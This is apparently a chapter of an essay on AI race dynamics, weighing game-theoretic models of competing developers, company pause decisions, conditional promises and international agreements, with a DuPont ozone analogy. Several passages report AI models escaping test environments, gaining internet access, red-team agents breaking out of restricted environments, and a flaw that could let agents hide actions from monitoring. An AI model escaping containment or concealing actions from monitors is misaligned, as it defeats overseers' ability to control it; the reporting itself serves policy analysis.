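### Why careful teams cut corners

The calculation above treats each developer's carefulness as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in which teams choose how careful to be, and competition affects their choice.

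Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's level of care. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team is equally happy for a rival to succeed, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

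Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each team's best choice, given that the others reason the same way, is

care = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less care, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking a gamble. With μ and e both set at 1, two teams choose a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and it is 80%.

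If every team can see how skilled the others are, the leading team can take a level of care up to its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second-place team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. With μ and e still at 1, the gap between two teams averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. With five teams, the gap between the top two averages one sixth, and the chance rises from 80% to 83%.

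Everyone is less safe when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know can't tell whether cutting a corner will make it win, so it keeps some of its precautions. But a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it can't keep them and stay ahead.

Real AI companies know a good deal about one another. Amodei writes that America's frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the model, such small leads leave little room for care. OpenAI has recently made its progress easier to see. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman announced that the company would publish its models' perplexity. They call this measure of how well a model predicts text their closest approximation to a model's IQ, and they want it to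 become the basis for shared safety standards. If companies agree on those standards, the figures could help to enforce them. Until then, judging by the model, publishing the figures could make the race a little more dangerous.

The model's percentages aren't forecasts. If skill matters far more than cutting corners (a large μ), teams can be perfectly careful and still compete, and the danger disappears. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas companies release AI models every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. The most important limitation for the replacement argument is that no team in the model is careful by nature. They all respond to the same incentives, so adding a well-meaning team has the same effect as adding any other. A defender of Anthropic has to claim that its founders' values, or its unusual legal structure as a public benefit corporation,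 will keep it careful under pressure that would make other companies cut corners.

### Do rivals copy the careful company?

Amodei's argument for Anthropic doesn't depend only on building AI first. In his November 2026 essay, he says a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible so that other companies adopt them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the symbols used earlier, he is claiming that *a* can be negative. If Anthropic's example lowered its rivals' risk from 20% to 17%, after allowing for any extra hurry, the world would be safer even if Anthropic never built anything first.

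Amodei describes how this works in recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices whether or not they care about them, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

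Amodei's example to CFR was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. It divides models into levels of danger and requires stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. Amodei said the other companies all did the same within a few months, which is partly true. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight. Meta and xAI waited until February 2025, after promising governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish one. Anthropic's example probably influenced the other companies, but governments deserve some of the credit.

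OpenAI also matched Anthropic's September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to thezvi, neither company has fully kept it, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. So rivals do copy Anthropic, but the clearest examples are documents and promises, which require much less sacrifice than holding back a model. Anthropic has also published its research on what inside AI models makes them behave as they do, which Amodei says had no commercial value for its first four years. Rivals can use that research whether or not they share Anthropic's values.

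Safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Amodei and several colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, on training AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They wanted to make AI do what people intend. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, the helpful assistant it released in November 2022. OpenAI had been founded so that somebody other than Google would lead, but the release made Google go faster. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

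Anthropic's effect is harder to estimate because it held back its first model until after ChatGPT had started the race. But Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top works best for the company in front. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes this problem more pressing. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and he names Anthropic among the companies where this is happening.

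Amodei adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still push others to improve, though with less influence. thezvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place. He thinks Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. Since he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, he doesn't think the second race justifies the first. Amodei could reply that a company a year behind would lose the customers, recruits and invitations to Washington that make its example influential. Nobody has measured how quickly that influence fades as a company falls behind. If it fades slowly, Anthropic could do most of the same good with much less hurry.

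### Everyone is the careful one

Each new company's founders have had a reason to think they would be safer than the last, but only one company can be the most careful. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues then wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk later wanted an alternative to both Google and OpenAI. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, left and started a company named Safe Superintelligence.

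Suppose that one company is building AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and four others join the race because each believes that it would be safer. All five are equally careful, and each new entrant raises everyone's risk by 2 percentage points. The risk is now 28%, but each of the four still thinks it helped. They needn't be dishonest to think so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They explain that when several people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. Similarly, people who doubt that they could build AI more safely than Google don't found AI companies.

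One could try to correct for this bias by asking what a company would do if a more careful rival pulled ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an admirable commitment to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. The replacement argument requires this, because a company has no reason to replace someone who is at least as careful. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and in its November 2026 essay it said it wanted many companies to succeed, which fits poorly with a plan to stand aside for one of them.

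Cutting corners often helps a company compete, so careful developers can't assume that line 2 fails because reckless companies are incompetent. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two good examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before crashes that killed 346 people, yet both remained giants of their industries.

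*If Anyone Builds It* also complains that observers judge Anthropic relative to its competitors. A company can be the safest of five and still be far too dangerous. In the example above, the careful developer's 10% risk is half its rivals', but if the catastrophe were extinction, that would still mean 800 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The comparison with worse companies matters when deciding whether to enter a race that nobody can stop, but it doesn't show that any company in the race has made its AI safe enough.

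### Slowing down alone

The earlier calculation assumed that the careful developer's own risk was 10%. Keeping the risk that low depends partly on the developer being willing to stop when a model isn't safe. Anthropic originally promised to do so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

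The change follows from the replacement argument. If a careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, it gives up its chance of building first and leaves development to them. But the change also weakens the case that Anthropic is the careful company, because Anthropic reserves the right to continue without adequate safeguards when the race is close. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that teams will take the most risk in close races. Anyone who had put Anthropic's own risk at 10% because of the promise should have raised the figure when Anthropic dropped it. The change also weakens the race to the top, since rivals who had copied the policy could now copy the exception. OpenAI had already reserved a similar right in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

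Yet both companies slowed down later in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

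OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training brought some security improvements. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found routes to the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. Outside evaluators had found other flaws in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

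Anthropic's delays were longer and, by its own account, precautionary. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Earlier in the year, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

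Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is done. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. These complaints are fair, but the delay probably happened. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where, as the blogger concedes, a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but index funds were due to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

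So one company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so without collapsing and without a promise from the other, though both say it set them back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and if a company's lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

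OpenAI paused after break-outs that would have embarrassed any company, so its pauses are weaker evidence of what a company will do when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, and it came even though the company had already withdrawn its promise to pause. But all of these stops were much shorter than the waits of a year or more that are often best in Bostrom's model, and a company with a lead of a few months would lose it during a wait that long.

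## Does the race justification commit developers to accept an agreement?

Competition gives a developer a reason to hurry only while its rivals are free to hurry too, so anyone who relies on it seems to take on a commitment:

1. The developer accepts that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. It builds at its present pace because rivals would otherwise overtake it.
3. A verified agreement that bound those rivals would remove that reason.
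4. So the developer should accept such an agreement.

Line 2 concerns only how fast a company builds AI, because the company may have other reasons for building it at all. Line 3 holds only if the agreement binds the rivals the developer fears. If Anthropic hurries because of China, a pact among American companies does not remove its reason to hurry. If it hurries because of OpenAI, a treaty with China that lets American companies race each other does not remove that reason either.

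Companies don't sign treaties, so for a company, accepting an agreement means obeying its limits, letting inspectors in, and not paying lobbyists to weaken it. A developer could be ready to do all that while waiting quietly for governments to draft one. Critics usually think a worried developer should also campaign for an agreement, or give up revenue or some of its lead now to help bring one about. Neither duty follows from the four lines alone. The developer has a duty to campaign only if its support would make an agreement more likely, and a duty to make sacrifices only if the improved chance is worth what it gives up.

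### Promises that depend on other people

Amodei accepted line 2 almost word for word in January 2026, on stage with Hassabis at Davos. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei said he would also prefer more time, and the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he answered that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if America stopped selling China advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

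So Amodei's quarrel was with the feasibility of an agreement. He didn't claim that he would want to race even if he had one.

Hassabis went a little further that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to join, and he said, "I think so." He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. In a newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright pointed out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to be willing. That's true, but his answer was consistent with what he had told Axios (2025) a year earlier, that rules for AI have to be international because otherwise nations will compete.

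Chang's hypothetical became less far-fetched in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. Some of the endorsements committed the companies to little. Musk's was "Dario is right" and a repost of an old interview, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But these companies can no longer easily explain their pace by pointing to an American rival that refuses to slow down. They can still say that they don't trust one another, or that competition law is an obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

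OpenAI made the most specific conditional promise long before this. Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and a typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

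In April 2026 Altman (2026) set out a new list of principles, *Our principles*, that doesn't mention the promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the promise's status is unclear. Altman writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't explain the promise's absence. He also writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is only an expectation, whereas the charter made a commitment, but it fits an international agreement better than the old promise did, because helping one favoured rival to win would still leave everybody else racing.

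A conditional promise is worth little until somebody specifies what counts as slowing down, who has to join, and who decides whether they have. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes one way to do this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, both its maker and the other developers would pause. A company that means what Hassabis said could sign such an agreement in advance, to take effect once enough of its rivals had signed.

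### A race between two players

Whether signatures would be enough depends on how dangerous racing is. Take two evenly matched players, which could be companies or states, and let each choose to go fast or slow. Winning the race is worth 10, sharing the result is worth 6, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is also worth 0. Going slow is safe, and going fast leads to catastrophe with probability p. (All the numbers are invented. If both go fast, assume that the risk is still p and that each has an even chance of winning.)

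If your rival goes slow, you get 6 by going slow too, or 10(1 − p) by racing past. Racing is better when

10(1 − p) > 6, which is the same as p < 40%

The table shows what you get in each case. If your rival goes fast, you get 0 by going slow and 5(1 − p) by going fast, so going fast is better for you unless catastrophe is certain (p = 1).

| | Risk 10% | Risk 25% | Risk 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
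| You go fast, your rival goes slow | 9 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Both go fast | 4.5 | 3.75 | 2 |
| You go slow, your rival goes fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risk is below 40%, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the hockey players' choice about helmets. A promise won't hold, because each player gains by breaking it. The players need a penalty, or at least a good chance of noticing cheating in time to respond. At a risk of 25%, a player who cheats successfully gets 7.5, but one whose rival notices and starts racing gets 3.75. Cheating is worse than complying if the rival has a better than 40% chance of noticing in time. At a risk of 10%, that chance has to be better than two in three.

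When the risk is above 40%, the best reply to a slow rival is to go slow. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. Neither player wants to cheat, but each will race if it expects the other to, so trust may be enough to keep both slow. The higher the risk, the less trust they need. At a risk of 60%, going slow is the better choice for a player who sees a better than even chance that its rival will too. At 80%, a one-in-five chance is enough.

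If the risk is over 10%, as Hubinger estimates, or 25%, as Amodei does, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. An informal agreement between chief executives would then probably not last, and Amodei has good reason to insist that an agreement be enforceable.

But the 40% threshold depends on the assumption that sharing is worth 6 when winning is worth 10. Someone who mainly wants AI to cure diseases should care much less about who builds it. If sharing is worth 9 to them, the threshold falls to 10%. A developer who puts the risk at 25%, and would still race past a rival that had slowed down, must value sharing at less than 7.5, which means that more than a quarter of the value it places on winning comes from beating the rival.

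The result also changes if one player is well ahead. Suppose it would win a race four times out of five. At a risk of 10%, racing is then worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 to the leader, so it should turn down even an agreement that nobody could break. That is coherent, but the leader can no longer defend itself with line 2, because it is racing out of an expectation of winning and a preference for winning over sharing, not a fear that others will overtake it. Asking a developer whether it would sign such an agreement can therefore help reveal why it is racing.

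The players may also disagree about p. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's objection to slowing down, that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who thinks the risk is 5% expects 9.5 from racing past a slow rival, and would prefer that to the 6 from both slowing down, however much they trusted the rival. This is a good reason for developers to campaign for an agreement as well as wait for one. They see their models' failures first, and a government that doesn't know about the danger won't take it into account when negotiating.

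How much a developer should give up to help bring about an agreement depends on whether it counts only its own payoff or also the lives at risk. In the example, at a risk of 25%, an agreement raises each player's payoff from 3.75 to 6. If a developer's efforts made an agreement 2 percentage points more likely, they would be worth 0.045 to the developer, or about 1% of what it expects from racing, so a selfish company shouldn't give up much to make them. But if the catastrophe is extinction, the same 2 points prevent 0.02 × 0.25 × 8 billion = 40 million expected deaths, and a company that says it exists to protect humanity has to count those too.

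### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a race are better reasons to avoid it. For the sake of argument, the paper assumes, as people who favour a race must, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. It then works out what would happen.

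First, the race could cause a war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power means being able to stop it from retaliating. China would therefore have to treat an American superintelligence as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not have noticed what superintelligence can do, but then it isn't racing and America has no reason to race either. America might hide the project, but its enormous size would make that hard. Or China might hold off attacking because it expects to win the race, but then the race is so close that America has no time to spare for safety.

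If China can steal the finished model, America's lead is worth little, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

If America gets through all this and builds the system, it will still have to control that system. America's advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for other states to catch up, and the faster AI improves, the less time people have to work out how to control it. The system would also, by assumption, be stronger than any army.

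Even a system that obeyed orders would be dangerous, because a company, a project leader or a group of security officials who could use it to defeat China could also use it to defeat Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

In the two-player example, each of these dangers adds to p. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of war is 15%, of losing control 10%, and of the winners abusing their power 25%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 57%, so p is about 43%. Each danger alone is well below 40%, but together they exceed it, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Someone who considers only rogue AI will underestimate how much a government stands to gain from restraint.

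Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table makes sense only if the second player's payoff is read first. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than one in nine. They therefore think that verification can be far from perfect and still be good enough.

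But those payoffs assume that racing past a rival is hardly better than losing to it. In the earlier example, p would have to be 88% to make cheating equally unattractive. Katzke and Futerman reply that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. It does, but the states then need to trust each other more. If the payoff for racing past a rival were 9 instead of 2, each state would have to see at least a 50% chance that the other would hold back.

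Without an agreement, a rational state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose America is 90% confident that it could control the system. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, and considers that as bad as losing control. America should then build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk. To change this, an agreement has to bring the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%, but it doesn't have to make Chinese cheating impossible.

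Some people would consider extinction worse than domination. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with him has more reason to hold back, because they may consider a 10% risk of extinction worse than a 20% risk of domination.

A developer who denies that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage escapes the trap but greatly weakens line 2, because coming second by a few months is much less frightening if the advantage would be gradual. The weaker part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its assumption that governments understand the dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but self-interest will do that only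 if their leaders believe the race could kill them.

### What if an authoritarian state gains?

Anthropic's main worry about an agreement is that China would benefit. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and must not squander their large lead in computing power. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave China behind the US and its allies.

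This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, and to an agreement that China could secretly break. It is much weaker against the agreement in line 3, which binds China and which outsiders check. No real agreement would be perfect, so suppose there is a chance c that China cheats undetected and wins outright. The agreement is then worth 6(1 − c) to America, which is better than an even race with a 25% risk of catastrophe as long as c is below 37.5%. This calculation doesn't show how well inspectors could do in practice, but anyone who opposes every imperfect agreement has to explain why an uncontrolled race is safer.

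An agreement might also work without China at first. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that if foreign AI companies depend heavily on what American models reveal in public, American companies could slow frontier development on their own and keep their lead. Nobody has measured that dependence. Amodei accepts that the size of America's lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down by themselves.

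Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the idea that a bigger lead would make America safe. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and does the same, and both end up in more danger. Bauschard also asks what it means to lead, on which capabilities and for how long, and why anyone should assume that America will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, soldiers and alliances.

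The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of this rivalry to American policy. It reports that in 2021 and 2022, concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular, and sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. Chinese officials have to judge the intent behind those controls. Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating with China about safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times complaining that his proposal would also shut China out of governing AI.

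Even so, both countries could benefit from a deal that kept America ahead. Suppose America would win a race four times out of five, at a 25% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 6 to America and 1.5 to China, so an agreement that gave America 8 and China 4 would be better for both. But governments often reject such bargains because they find them humiliating or expect the stronger side to ask for more later. China would also have to believe that America wasn't using the time to prepare a final sprint. Bauschard's criticism is most useful here, because the more America talks about dominance, the less likely China is to believe that.

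### Who would hold the power?

Some people who fear a race also fear an international authority strong enough to stop one. Such a body could favour its most powerful members, spy on ordinary computer users, or refuse to ever lift its restrictions.

How serious this objection is depends on what the authority does. Inspectors who count chips and visit data centres would have limited power, like those from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who inspect nuclear plants around the world without governing any country. A single international project to build superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because whoever ran it would control something that nobody else had. Hassabis has long wanted scientists to take the last steps towards human-level AI together, in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. His idea needs a much better answer to the objection than a limit on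 all developers would.

The race concentrates power too. Altman has written that human-level AI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is for nobody to have the ring. He proposes sharing the technology widely. But the winner of a race to superintelligence would have that power at least for a while, and would have to choose to give it up. Under an international agreement with inspectors from rival states, at least several parties could object from the start. A developer who rejects such an agreement because of the danger of concentrated power should also explain what would restrain its own power.

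### Who writes the rules?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plans for regulation "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. In AI, the equivalent of generics would be open models that anyone can download and run cheaply.

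Rules can hurt some companies more than others, and their design determines which ones. A costly licence is easiest for the biggest companies to afford. A limit on how fast the frontier advances most restricts the companies at the frontier and gives the others time to catch up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal that would apply only to developers of the most capable models. This would spare small companies, but it also means that Anthropic has helped decide which developers the rules would cover.

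Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, though he doesn't assume the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that everything Amodei proposed in September would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any of it that got in its way.

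Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks tolerate those supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one, and that an evaluator who earns as much will depend on the same investors as Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

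Anthropic has proposed a partial answer to this. As The Decoder describes it, the proposal would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and would assign them through a system, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. That would help only if a government ran the system.

Karpf's criticism supports a binding agreement more than it undermines one. He objects to the AI industry regulating itself, and under line 4 a developer would accept limits it doesn't control. If a company would support only an agreement it drafted, we have to doubt that it was hurrying because of competition. Rules written by someone else would remove that reason just as well if they bound everyone and outsiders checked compliance.

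### A developer with two reasons

If a developer builds AI both because it fears being overtaken and because it hopes to cure cancer, an agreement signed by every rival would remove only the first reason. Amodei is in this position. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and an agreement that China accepted would answer only the objection that a pause is infeasible.

The remaining reason supports building AI, but not necessarily this fast, since most of the medical benefits would still come after a short delay. Amodei himself writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

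The argument applies to Anthropic only if it would train its models more slowly without competitors. By Amodei's account at Davos, the race does determine his pace. If it didn't, line 2 wouldn't be true of Anthropic, and the company would have to defend its pace by the benefits alone.

A developer who builds superintelligence because he doesn't want to be overtaken is committed to accepting a treaty that limits it until people know how to build it safely. He isn't committed to accepting a permanent ban, because that would take away benefits such as cures along with the danger.

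### DuPont changes sides

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* praises the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to keep new DNA technologies safe, but observes that commercial rivals rarely hold back. DuPont is a partial exception. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and hairspray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence, but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable science showed they endangered health.

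DuPont then spent about a decade opposing regulation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while many other countries kept using them. In the early 1980s, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. These would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have bought them while a competitor could still sell CFCs.

In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. It had commercial reasons too. American producers feared that Congress would regulate them alone and leave their foreign competitors unregulated. An international limit would prevent that disadvantage and create a market for substitutes in which DuPont could expect to do well. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) put this motive in the title of their study of the company's strategy, *There's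 Money in the Air*. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade and restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

DuPont's position before 1986 resembles an AI developer's today. If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its customers would have bought them elsewhere and the ozone layer would have benefited little. DuPont campaigned for an international agreement before one existed, and the agreement removed that excuse. DuPont's support was self-interested, as critics suspect Anthropic's is, but the ozone layer is slowly recovering anyway.

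But DuPont gave up much less than an AI company would. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. DuPont could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, but nobody knows whether narrower AI systems could replace superintelligence. No government thought CFCs would let it dominate its enemies. Scientists could also measure the damage from CFCs while there was still time to reverse it, but a developer that waits for equally clear proof that it has lost control of a superintelligence may find out too late.

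DuPont's old promise also had a weakness that the treaty didn't fix, because it let DuPont decide when the science was good enough. In early March 1988, three US senators asked the company to honour the promise, and its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The decision had taken fourteen years, and by then DuPont's competitors faced limits of their own. The promise in OpenAI's charter also leaves the decision to the company that made it.

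## What the heads of AI companies have proposed

AI companies were asking for international limits on their own work long before 2026. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and suggested two ways to coordinate. Governments could set up one project that the leading developers would join, or everyone could agree to cap how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

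They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to let international inspectors examine its systems, audit it and restrict what it released. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting what such an agency might one day require. The three didn't say how high the yearly cap should be, or what OpenAI would do if nobody else agreed to one.

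The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to carry out full inspections in the United States and China, because the AI systems most in need of inspection are there.

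Two days after the post appeared, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He took this back later that week. The Act mostly concerned existing AI, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but he was plainly more comfortable with limits on future systems than on the ones OpenAI was selling.

### Testing is not pacing

Amodei's main proposal of June 2026 was much more modest than a yearly cap. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. He wants independent testers to check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He accepts that AI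 may one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that tougher measures might then be necessary, but he doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

A developer could keep improving its models at any speed as long as they passed these tests. The tests would slow the race only if models failed or if testing delayed the next model.

For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and safety standards, deny chips to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met the coalition's terms. A US-led coalition also came up at the G7 summit that month. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The Decoder calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Common standards would help against careless developers inside the coalition, but if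 falling behind is as dangerous as Amodei says, a country that the coalition shuts out has a strong reason to develop AI faster.

In July, a month after Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that month. The statement later reached 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

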